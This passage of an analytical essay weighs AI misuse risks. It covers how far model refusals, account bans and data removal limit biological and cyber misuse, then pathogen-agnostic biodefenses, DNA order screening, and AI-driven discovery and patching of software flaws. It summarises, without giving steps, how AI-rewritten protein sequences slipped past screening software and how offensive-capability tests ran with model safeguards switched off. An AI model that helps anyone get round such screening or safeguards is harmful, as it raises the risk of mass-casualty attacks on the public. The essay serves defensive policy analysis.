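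They also show refusals working in a limited sense. The bird flu researcher got much weaker help than the best model could have given. How much this matters depends on what else is available. The chikungunya group could turn to a less cautious competitor, so one company's refusal reduced the help available to them only by the difference between the two companies' models.

### Taking the knowledge out of the model

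Refusals and bans do little to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, but its developer can try to keep it from learning the dangerous material. Moonshot did this with material on cyberattacks before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026), removing it from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

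The model thus failed about twice as often, on 19% of the test rather than 9.5%. Clever phrasing of a request doesn't undo this effect. But the previous Kimi model had failed on 33%, so an attacker who switched to the new one would still be far better off. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and careful reasoning about how a system works, and a developer can't remove those abilities without ruining the product. A determined group could also train the downloaded model on the missing material.

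Removing data might work better in biology, where a project can depend on specialized facts that have few other uses, but we can't tell from the hacking result whether it would. A developer could also turn off refusals for a trusted vaccine researcher by changing a setting on their account, but couldn't restore removed knowledge that way.

### What would settle it

The most useful next study would repeat the laboratory trial with current models and many more people. Assume that 6.6% of novices finish with the internet alone, as in 2025, and that AI doubles this to 13.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

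*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. This gives roughly 320 people in each group, or about four times as many as took part in the first trial. Giving participants more time might reduce the number, because more of them would finish. Comparing how far people get would also help, since that uses information from those who fail.

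A repeated trial could also measure the safeguards. The participants in 2025 used models without classifiers, so the result shows what the models can do but not what blocking prevents. A new trial could compare three groups: one limited to the internet, one using a model as released to the public, and one using the same model without safeguards. This would show how much of any uplift the safeguards remove. If the second group did as well as the third, the case for refusals would be much weaker. A fourth group of trained biologists would test the worry that people who already know what to ask gain the most.

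No developer can run an eight-week trial for every new model, so the University of Virginia's study of whether benchmark scores predict laboratory skill is important. If they do, a developer could estimate uplift from a test that takes hours. If they don't, scores on written tests should carry much less weight in release decisions than they do now.

To test safeguards, companies could hire people to act like patient attackers, spreading harmless stand-in projects over months and across several providers, and record how much help each person got before anyone noticed. Companies could also publish how long real offenders had been active before they were banned and how quickly they came back. Even then, nobody could count the people who dropped the idea after one refusal, because they leave almost no trace. Refusals may affect this group most.

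## Can biological defenses work against any pathogen?

Refusals and bans do little to stop a foreign institute that keeps opening new accounts, or anyone who runs an open-weight model. If one of them makes and releases a pathogen, everyone else depends on the defenses that hospitals, building owners and health authorities already have. They can't know which pathogen to prepare for. The Soviet weapons program alone tried to combine smallpox with Ebola and engineered a strain of plague that resisted more than 15 kinds of antibiotics.

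*The Four Pillars* (Snyder-Beattie, 2025) argues that defenders don't need to know in advance which pathogen they will face. The number of possible pathogens is enormous, but they can enter the human body in only a few ways. The lungs are the hardest to protect because people can't stop breathing, whereas rich countries have largely dealt with germs in drinking water. Snyder-Beattie, who then ran the biosecurity program at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposes four defenses: protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out ("biohardening"), detection that doesn't look for any particular germ, and drugs and vaccines developed once the threat is known. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Snyder-Beattie, the team behind the plan thinks it could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. The evidence is stronger for some of the defenses than for others.

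### Reusable respirators

An elastomeric respirator is a rubber or silicone mask that seals against the face and has replaceable filters. Its protection factor is the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside, so a factor of 100 means the wearer inhales 1% of the particles. Snyder-Beattie puts disposable N95 masks at about 10 to 100 and elastomeric respirators at about 100 to more than 1,000. An elastomeric respirator can also last six months in use without new filters and more than ten years in storage.

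If an infected person and a colleague both wear masks with a protection factor of 100, and the masks filter both inhaled and exhaled air, the colleague's exposure falls 10,000-fold. Snyder-Beattie thinks this might stop transmission between people even in the worst case, because a person can breathe out only so many particles. But many existing masks release exhaled air through an unfiltered valve, so only the colleague's mask reduces exposure, and the reduction is 100-fold.

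The calculation also assumes that people keep their masks on. Suppose the two colleagues share a room all day and take their masks off together for 5% of the time, to eat. The remaining exposure is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.05

or a 20-fold reduction instead of a 10,000-fold one. A better filter would hardly change this, but a separate place to eat would. Snyder-Beattie expects people to wear the masks carefully if infection means certain death. That seems right, but it is less clear that they would do so for months against a disease that kills one person in a hundred.

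Trials of masks in ordinary use have been disappointing. In *N95 Respirators vs Medical Masks for Preventing Influenza Among Health Care Personnel*, Radonovich, Simberkoff and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned American clinic staff to wear one or the other. Staff caught confirmed influenza in 8.2% of the seasons they worked with N95s and 7.2% with medical masks, so the better filter brought no measurable benefit. They wore the masks when they were near patients with respiratory illness, and could still catch influenza in the break room or at home. The trial is good evidence that part-time use loses much of the benefit of a better filter. It provides little evidence about power station workers who wear elastomeric respirators throughout a shift during a lethal epidemic.

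Factories and some hospitals already use these respirators, but the plan needs a much larger stockpile. Snyder-Beattie wants 30 million for the United States by the end of 2027, stored so that critical workers can get one within 24 hours. By different estimates, 12 to 45 million Americans would have to leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running, so 30 million respirators could be more than enough or too few.

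### Cleaner air

Ventilation replaces the air in a room, filtration removes particles from it, and far-ultraviolet light damages airborne germs. At a wavelength of around 222 nanometers, the light barely penetrates the outer layer of human skin. Engineers compare all three methods in air changes per hour. In a well-mixed room with a steady source of germs, the concentration is inversely proportional to the total removal rate. If a room has two air changes per hour and a filter adds the equivalent of four more, the concentration falls to a third of its previous level.

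By this measure, far-ultraviolet light is very effective. Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022), in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, released bacteria into a chamber with three air changes per hour. Five lamps cut the concentration of live bacteria by 98.4%, as much as another 184 air changes per hour would have.

Results in real buildings are much weaker. For *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) switched ultraviolet units on and off in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. Respiratory infections were 9% lower with the units on, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 23% lower to 9% higher. A second, week-by-week analysis of the same data found a clearer fall of about 12%. The units used an older kind of ultraviolet light,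 and residents could infect one another in bedrooms or through staff who helped them wash and dress.

The main doubt about clean air is therefore how much infection happens through the shared air of a treated room rather than at close range or somewhere else. Far-ultraviolet lamps produce a little ozone, so rooms with them still need ventilation. The lamps are on sale, but few ordinary buildings have them.

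For emergencies, Snyder-Beattie suggests measures that need no new built-in equipment. One is triethylene glycol, a vapor that appears to kill airborne germs and to be safe to breathe. American industry already makes enough each year to treat all the country's industrial floor space continuously. Another is to make filters from household insulation and push air through them with a furnace fan. The goal is for a randomly chosen group of people to be able to convert a building within two weeks to keep out 99.9% to 99.999% of pathogens in the environment. Snyder-Beattie calls the household version speculative and wants it tested or ruled out before anyone relies on it.

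### When cleaner air ends an outbreak

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while *R* is above 1 and dies out when it stays below 1. If cleaner air is the only change, then

new *R* = old *R* × (1 − *s* × *c* × *e*)

where *s* is the share of transmission that happens indoors, *c* is the share of that indoor transmission that happens in treated rooms, and *e* is the reduction in those rooms.

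Suppose that 90% of transmission is indoors, every room is treated, and treatment halves transmission. The multiplier is 1 − 0.9 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.55. Each outbreak in the table starts with 100 cases, and the table shows the number of new cases ten rounds of infection later, ignoring immunity.

| Old *R* | New *R* | New cases in round 10, untreated air | New cases in round 10, treated air | Result |
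|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.83 | About 5,800 | About 15 | The outbreak ends |
| 3 | 1.65 | About 5.9 million | About 15,000 | The outbreak slows |

Cutting transmission by 45% shrinks an outbreak only if *R* was below 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, beforehand. Seasonal influenza is usually below that threshold, and the first strain of the COVID-19 virus was above it. Even when the cut only slows an outbreak, it prevents infections and leaves more time for other measures. In the simplest epidemic model, an outbreak with an *R* of 3 eventually infects about 94% of people, while one with an *R* of 1.65 infects about 67%. If isolation and masks then cut the remaining transmission by 40%, *R* falls from 1.65 to 0.99, and the outbreak starts to shrink, though only slowly.

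Universal coverage is the least realistic assumption. If *R* were 1.5 before treatment, treated rooms would have to account for about three quarters of indoor transmission for the outbreak to end. If they accounted for a fifth, *R* would fall only to about 1.37.

Halving the germs in the air also may not halve infections. A common model gives the chance of infection as 1 − e^(−*d*), where *d* is the inhaled dose, scaled so that a dose of 1 infects 63% of people. Halving a dose of 0.1 cuts the risk from 9.5% to 4.9%, but halving a dose of 3, which someone might inhale by sitting beside a very infectious person all day, cuts it only from 95% to 78%.

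### Sequencing everything in a sample

An ordinary laboratory test detects one pathogen, while metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software then searches the fragments for sequences that resemble a known pathogen, show signs of engineering, or become steadily more common over time. Wastewater sampling covers everyone who uses the sewer without requiring their cooperation, but most of the genetic material in wastewater doesn't come from pathogens. Nasal swabs contain much more of a respiratory virus, but travelers or patients must agree to provide them.

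The expected number of fragments from a new virus is the number of fragments read times the virus's share of the sample. If the virus makes up one fragment in 100 million (an invented figure), a laboratory that reads a billion fragments will see about ten, while one that reads 50 million will probably see none. The main technical doubt is sensitivity, which depends on how much sequencing somebody pays for and how much virus infected people shed into the sewer. Nobody can know in advance how much of an unknown virus people will shed.

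Snyder-Beattie's goal is to recognize any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world would be infected. If infections double every three days, that means detecting it when about 0.1% of people have been infected. Growing from 0.1% to 50% takes nine doublings, or 27 days, which is slightly less than a month. About eight million people make up 0.1% of the world. Sequencing would detect the pathogen too late to protect them, and if the disease is deadly, many of them will die regardless of the response.

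Sequencing can identify a pathogen that no one has seen before. Chinese scientists used it on fluid from patients' lungs to identify the virus behind COVID-19 and published its genome in January 2020. But those patients were already in the hospital, and most countries waited until March to impose strong measures. Sequencing helps more against a disease that spreads silently for years, as HIV did, because doctors may have no unusual patients to notice.

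Deployment is mostly at the pilot stage. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls for a national US system with legal requirements for how many people it covers and how fast it detects a threat. The report also recommends a dedicated fund that releases emergency money automatically, so the system doesn't depend on annual budgets.

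### Drugs and vaccines for an unknown disease

A vaccine platform is a manufacturing method that stays much the same from one vaccine to the next. An mRNA vaccine, for instance, delivers genetic instructions for one piece of a virus, and a company can change the instructions without redesigning the rest. The first mRNA vaccine for COVID-19 prevented about 95% of symptomatic cases in its main trial, and Britain authorized it less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to reduce that time to 100 days.

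Even 100 days would be too long without other defenses. If an infection is detected when 0.1% of the population has caught it, cases would have to double no faster than every 11 days for less than half the population to be infected 100 days later, and the rest would still need their injections. Masks and cleaner air could slow the spread that much.

It is doubtful that a vaccine platform would work against *every* pathogen, because making a vaccine quickly still requires knowing what to put in it. For COVID-19, earlier work on related coronaviruses had shown which protein to use. HIV still has no vaccine after more than four decades. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend developing prototype vaccines for prioritized families of viruses, which is a sensible way to get a head start but again depends on a list of threats. Snyder-Beattie offers only a "hunch" that countermeasures could in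 theory work against every biological weapon.

Broad-spectrum drugs have a similar problem. Some block machinery that several viruses share, but no antiviral works against most viruses, and an attacker may choose or make a resistant strain. Other drugs act on the patient's body. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, the cheap steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators from 41% to 29% by calming a dangerous immune response. It didn't help patients who needed no oxygen. A drug like this could help against other diseases that kill in the same way, but doctors would have to learn during the outbreak which patients it helps. For that reason, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want major hospitals to keep trial contracts ready.

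OpenAI hopes that AI can speed up the scientific part of this work. In May 2026 it announced, in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, that it would pay for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying whether such tools can help it choose better candidate drugs to simulate and test. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen altered enzymes for treatments, and CEPI has access for its vaccine work, including work on an Ebola outbreak under way at the time. The announcement describes intentions and gives no results. A model might save weeks in choosing a vaccine candidate, but trial volunteers still have to be vaccinated and followed long enough to see whether the vaccine is safe.

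### Attacks that these defenses miss

In 1984, members of the Rajneesh movement put salmonella on restaurant salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill. Clean air would not have prevented any of those cases, and it would do little against a disease like Ebola, which spreads mainly through contact with body fluids.

Toxins pose different problems for these defenses. Filters can catch toxin particles, but a filter that takes 20 minutes to clean a room is too slow if people can inhale a harmful dose in two. Ultraviolet light works by damaging a germ's ability to reproduce, and toxins don't reproduce. A purified toxin may also contain too little genetic material for sequencing to detect. However, toxins don't spread from person to person, so an attacker has to produce enough for every victim.

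None of this equipment protects wheat or cattle either. Snyder-Beattie considers that a small gap, and in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* attributes more than 95% of biological risk to attacks on people and less than 5% to attacks on agriculture. These figures are one expert's guesses, but a country could plausibly import food more easily than it could survive a pandemic.

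Snyder-Beattie worries most about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. They might infect people, animals and plants, and persist in soil and dust. Keeping away from other people would then give no protection. A mask with a protection factor of 100 might not be enough outdoors, because masks can reduce what infected people breathe out but not what the soil releases. Finland and Switzerland have shelters built to keep out biological threats, but these could hold only about 0.2% of the world's population.

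Respirators and clean air are thus "pathogen-agnostic" only among airborne pathogens, but most of the plausible ways to kill millions of people with a pathogen involve an airborne one.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA synthesis screening acts earlier, when someone orders the genetic material for a pathogen. The usual check relies on a list of known dangerous sequences, so an attacker can try to evade it by ordering a different-looking sequence with the same function.

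AI makes it easier to evade screening software. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes using AI to rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins, many of which the software then missed. After its makers updated it, the software caught on average 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. All this took place on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed proteins would have been dangerous.

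Screening by function is meant to close the gap. The software predicts what a sequence's product would do, such as help a virus enter human cells, as well as checking whether the sequence resembles one on a list. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want American law to require function-based criteria. Such criteria are more agnostic than a list of pathogens, but someone still has to list the dangerous functions. The software will also miss some dangerous functions and predict others that aren't there, and many harmless genes share functions with harmful ones. A gene therapy company, for example, may have good reasons to order a protein that gets into human cells.

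A second weakness of screening is that scientists can now assemble genomes from such short fragments that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026). All three work at Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds screening, and they say they would give screening lower priority if it stopped being robust. Their goals for 2030 include having more than 80% of suppliers screen their orders and customers, and having 90% of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

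If those rates were independent, a randomly chosen supplier would catch a dangerous order 72% of the time. An attacker who tried three suppliers would have a 63% chance of getting at least one order through, unless police intervened after the first refusal. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would succeed every time. Reporting suspicious orders and keeping attackers unsure which suppliers are lax therefore matter as much as the software. The second is also one of Sentinel Bio's goals.

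Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1864, which OpenAI had endorsed, into law on September 30, according to his office's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), requires anyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA or benchtop DNA printers in California to follow the federal screening framework of September 2024, including the parts that were only recommendations. The penalty is at most $5,000 a day, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it.

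Under the law, later federal versions also don't count unless the legislature amends it. On November 5, 36 days after Newsom signed the law, the White House replaced the 2024 framework. According to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), suppliers will have to check every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of genetic code, with software verified by the federal standards agency NIST. NIST will test suppliers instead of relying on their own statements, and flagged orders will go to authorities such as the FBI. Benchtop printers will have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized.

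The two rules leave different gaps. The federal policy has the better standard, but it binds only buyers who take federal money for life sciences and doesn't come fully into force until October 2027. California's law also covers sales to privately funded buyers, but it holds suppliers to a standard that the federal government has abandoned. A company that makes its DNA outside California and sells only to privately funded customers in other states can ignore both. NTI wants Congress to pass rules that cover every supplier and to have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences. Hopkins (2026) points out in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that such rules could also reach foreign suppliers, because they want American customers.

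### Whether AI favors the attacker

AI can design a molecule in an afternoon, but air filters have to be physically made. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, conclude from this that AI speeds up offense much more than defense. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues agree that attackers have the advantage, because pathogens copy themselves while defenders need resources everywhere at once.

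Kaelber (2026) reports in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that in 2022, a team had to make and test about a thousand protein designs to get one that bound to a chosen target. By 2025 it needed about two, which puts the work within reach of small groups. Kaelber, who uses AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses jump between species, thinks moderately skilled people can already alter an existing virus to infect humans, evade drugs or cause different symptoms.

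The best reply is that stockpiled respirators don't become less effective when someone designs a new virus. They catch particles by size and movement, which depend little on the virus's genes. Attackers also can't change how people breathe, however fast they work.

The reply is right about filtration but overstates how much protection it provides. Suppose a worker without a mask would inhale a dose of 1, which carries a 63% chance of infection. A mask that cuts the dose by a factor of 100 lowers that chance to 1%. If an attacker makes a virus that needs only a hundredth as many particles to infect someone, the same air contains a dose of 100, and the masked worker's chance of infection returns to 63%. An attacker could also look for a virus that spreads before symptoms appear or survives on surfaces. It is unknown whether anyone can make such changes without weakening the virus in other ways.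 Designing around physical defenses is therefore much harder than designing around a vaccine or a list of sequences, but it is not impossible.

The bigger difficulty is that the number of capable attackers may grow before anyone has delivered the masks and filters. This is a reason to prefer blocking only if blocking can hold attackers off in the meantime. Kaelber doubts that it can in biology, because the most important design tools aren't chatbots.

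What to build first depends on how new the next pathogen is likely to be. Kaelber argues that the cornerstone should be the ability to fight pandemics of known viruses, because AI can't yet invent a virus from scratch and attackers still need physical supplies. Snyder-Beattie thinks a defense based on lists of pathogens is "ultimately doomed" against a determined adversary. Their disagreement may narrow, since scientists have already grown AI-designed viruses in the laboratory. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) treats this as a reason to build several layers of defense now. Kaelber and Snyder-Beattie both favor masks and clean air, which work against old and new respiratory viruses, but they differ over how much to rely on vaccines prepared for particular viral families.

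Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that biological defenses could also deter attacks. If potential attackers expect a biological weapon to fail, fewer may try to use one, so defenses could lower *N* in the formula for expected harm as well as *q* and *S*. This "deterrence by resilience" should work best on governments, which want an advantage from their weapons and can see what their rivals have built. It is less likely to discourage someone who would be satisfied with a few hundred deaths. Rather than relying on deterrence alone, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also recommend mandatory safety tests for advanced AI models.

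### Trials worth running

The effect of clean air on real infections is the most important number to pin down, since it could be anywhere from almost nothing to enough to end an influenza outbreak. Suppose 30% of care home residents catch a respiratory infection each winter, and treating the air cuts this to 24%. An ordinary trial would need about 860 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But residents of one home infect each other, so their results aren't independent. With 50 residents per home and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the number rises by a factor of

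1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

to nearly 3,000 people, or about 60 homes, in each group. The Australian trial had four homes in all, though switching the units on and off in each made better use of them. A larger trial should treat bedrooms as well as shared areas, and test far-ultraviolet light separately from filters.

A city could test respirators with a drill in which power and water workers collect them within 24 hours and wear them for several weeks of normal shifts. Sensors could record how often the seals break and when workers take the respirators off. The drill would replace the assumed 5% with a measurement, though it wouldn't show how workers behave when they are frightened.

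Detection is easier to test without waiting for an attack. Evaluators could add increasing amounts of harmless, made-up genetic sequences to wastewater samples without telling the laboratories, and measure how much it takes before someone raises an alarm. They could also test DNA suppliers by ordering disguised but harmless fragments under false names, and publish the overall failure rate without naming the suppliers that failed.

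## Can software be hardened faster than AI finds flaws?

In software, unlike in biology, finding a flaw is often much of the work of fixing it. Attackers and defenders search the same programs for the same flaws, and whoever finds one can use it to write an attack or a patch. Once every copy of a program is patched, the flaw is gone unless a programmer reintroduces it. The case for sharing powerful models with defenders is therefore strongest in cybersecurity.

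Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They usually have the source code, can test their own systems openly, and can protect every customer who installs a repair. But an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed.

A head start helps developers more when attackers tend to find the same flaws they do. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, its developers repair 500, and an attacker studying the original version then finds 20. If each side finds flaws at random, about ten of the attacker's 20 will still be exploitable. If both sides use similar models that tend to find the same flaws first, the developers will already have repaired most of the 20.

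### What Astra can break into

The security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra 226 tasks on current, real-world software and hardware, without planting any flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, adds results from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran those two tests without the safeguards that apply to customers.

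| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's real-system tasks: easy | 14% | 63% |
| Irregular's real-system tasks: medium | 15% | 30% |
| Irregular's real-system tasks: hard | 17% | 39% |
| Irregular's real-system tasks: elite | 0% | 0% |
| Irregular's long, multi-stage attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's evasion tasks | 51% | 52% |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
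| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

The last row is probably the most informative about exploiting known flaws, because a model may have read about older ones during training. Astra scores 100% on the original test but 39% on recent flaws, so the original test probably overstates its ability to exploit unfamiliar flaws, although the recent ones may also be harder. Astra scores about seven times as high as Sol on the recent flaws, a much larger improvement than on the old ones.

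Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's own tests on a hardened browser and operating system. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have got better results from the model. Either way, Astra failed most of Irregular's medium and hard tasks, so how well a system is built and configured still matters. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so these scores may understate what the newest model can do.

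### From a finding to an installed fix

After a search finds a possible flaw, someone has to confirm it, judge how serious it is, write a patch, check that the patch breaks nothing else, and release it. Every user then has to install it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), finders customarily publish a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner. The deadline pushes developers to act, but publication also exposes users who haven't yet installed a patch to attackers.

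The security company Rapid7 saw attackers begin to exploit 43 serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026, on average three days after the flaws were published (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In 34 of the 43 cases, the attacker needed neither a login nor a mistake by a user.

Defenders are much slower. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that organizations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw, up from 32 the year before. Poireault's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026) reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to use and 107 for others. The two companies studied different organizations and used different data. Both datasets predate this year's surge in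 flaws found with AI, so the current delay could be longer or shorter.

If organizations patch at a steady rate, the share still exposed after *t* days is

share exposed = 0.5^(*t* ÷ median days to patch)

Attackers had begun using 71% of the flaws that Rapid7 tracked by one week after publication. At that point, 89% of organizations would still be exposed if the median time to patch were 43 days, and 95% if it were 87 days. Reducing that share to 10% would require a median of about two days.

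Organizations don't need to patch everything that fast, because attackers use few of the published flaws. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) compared 248,176 public records with the 1,656 flaws on the US government's list of those known to have been exploited, about 0.7% as many. The median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 272 days, far longer than Rapid7's three. The median is long partly because the government started its list only in 2021 and then added many older flaws. But attackers do keep using old flaws, which works because many organizations never finish patching.

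The organizations in Verizon's study had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the government's list, down from 38% a year earlier. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that at 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of unrepaired serious flaws had been open for at least 90 days. These figures overstate the typical delay, because a count of open flaws misses most flaws fixed within a day, but they do show that firms leave many open for months.

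Some systems will never get a patch. The manufacturer of a hospital scanner may have gone out of business, or a water company may be unable to stop a controller long enough to update it. People also forget about old routers and cameras that are still connected to the internet. For these devices, finding flaws faster helps attackers more than defenders, unless the owner can disconnect or replace them.

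### Project Glasswing's backlog

Project Glasswing began in April 2026. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used the Mythos Preview model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before.

Most of the partners' results are hard to check because companies often fix their own software without announcing it. Open-source software, whose code anyone can read, provides better public evidence. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts of the flaws that Mythos and its other models have found in open-source software.

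| Stage reached by November 2, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The outside firms checked only 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. Maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and Anthropic notes that users may not have installed those patches.

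VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes, just 15 of them new between early September and early November. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas 629 includes every released fix, even if the maintainer never replied. The larger number is therefore the better measure of repairs. Many maintainers have also had little time to respond, because the public part of the ledger grew from 2,736 to 7,349 entries in those two months.

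VulnCheck is right to question how useful all these reports are. It says the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to decide on nine. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% such a rating. If disproving a report takes a maintainer an afternoon, a stream of weak ones can delay work on a serious one.

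VulnCheck also notes that attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it attributes to Anthropic. That is 0.45%, close to the 0.7% in Heaton's comparison, though attackers have had less time to use these flaws. The low rate is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because we would also expect few attacks if defenders had repaired them in time. VulnCheck also found about 1,650 duplicates, which it treats as a failure. Duplicates waste maintainers' time. But if other people had already reported many of those flaws, then different searchers often find the same ones, which makes a head start more valuable.

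Repairs go much faster when the person who receives the report controls the code and is paid to maintain it. In three weeks, companies used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix the serious Mythos findings that they patched. Other companies are adding repair capacity. Red Hat's Lightwell project, for example, had fixed 400 open-source flaws by October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*).

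*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the finding and repair of software flaws as a queue. If a team receives 50 genuine reports a month and can repair 40 flaws, its backlog grows by ten a month. If AI triples the reports but repairs stay at 40, the backlog grows by 110 a month, and sorting through it leaves less time for repairs. Meanwhile, more people know about flaws that attackers can still exploit. CIS's *Security Stagflation* reports that such backlogs have already forced curl and HackerOne to close bug bounty programs.

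Faster patching alone isn't enough either. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives a numerical example in which AI speeds up attacks, discovery and patching together. Patching keeps pace but discovery doesn't, and the number of attacks grows without limit. The two models imply that defenders should spend more on discovery or patching, whichever is slower. For volunteer projects at present, the slower one is almost certainly patching.

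### Removing whole classes of flaw

Each repair is permanent, but developers keep writing new code with new flaws in it. Suppose they add *b* flaws a year and remove a share *f* of all the flaws present. Over time, the number remaining settles at

*N* = *b* ÷ *f*

If developers add 100 flaws a year and remove half of those present, the program ends up with 200. Better searching and patching might raise the share removed, *f*, to 80%, which leaves 125. Preventing 70 of the 100 new flaws leaves 60, even if developers still remove only half of those present each year.

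Memory-safe programming languages can prevent many flaws in some programs. Much of the world's basic software is written in C or C++, which let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for some data, or keep using memory it has already released. An attacker can use such a mistake to overwrite other data and take control of the program. Rust, a memory-safe language, prevents most of these mistakes by checking, before the program runs, which part of it may use each piece of memory and for how long. Rust also stops a running program that tries to access memory outside the bounds of a list.

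Google has been writing more of Android's new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. The share of Android's security flaws that involve memory fell from over 70% in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. Vander Stoep (2025) estimates in *Rust in Android* that Android's C and C++ code has about 1,000 memory flaws per million lines, compared with 0.2 per million for its Rust code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, and Google caught that flaw before release. The true rate could be higher because the count is so small, but it is probably no more than about 1.1 discovered flaws per million lines, roughly 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

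Some of the gap may come from comparing newer Rust code with older C code that people have searched for longer. Rust also lets programmers switch off some checks where they need direct access to hardware, and about 4% of Android's Rust code does this. Still, no plausible correction would remove most of a difference this large. Adopting Rust didn't slow Google down. Its reviewers spent 25% less time on Rust changes than on C++ ones, and engineers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

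Memory-safe languages such as Rust can't prevent a programmer from forgetting to check a password. Attackers have used two of the flaws that Anthropic found. One of them, in the publishing program Ghost, let outsiders send their own commands to Ghost's database, even though Ghost is written in JavaScript, which is already memory-safe.

Formal verification can rule out more kinds of mistake. Engineers write a precise specification of what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it, and a computer checks every step of the proof. In 2009, researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took about 20 person-years. At the same rate, 30 million lines, about the size of Linux, would take nearly 70,000 person-years. AI could greatly reduce the work of writing proofs, but people would still have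 to decide what the specification should be. A proof also doesn't rule out attacks that the specification leaves out, such as learning a secret from how long a calculation takes.

Isolation limits the damage from flaws that remain. A modern browser, for instance, runs code from websites in a sandbox, a compartment with little access to the rest of the computer. In one of Irregular's tests, Astra ran its own code inside a common browser, but the testers had switched off the sandbox. In normal use, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. If an attacker had a 20% chance of finding each flaw, and the two were independent, the chance of finding both would be 4%.

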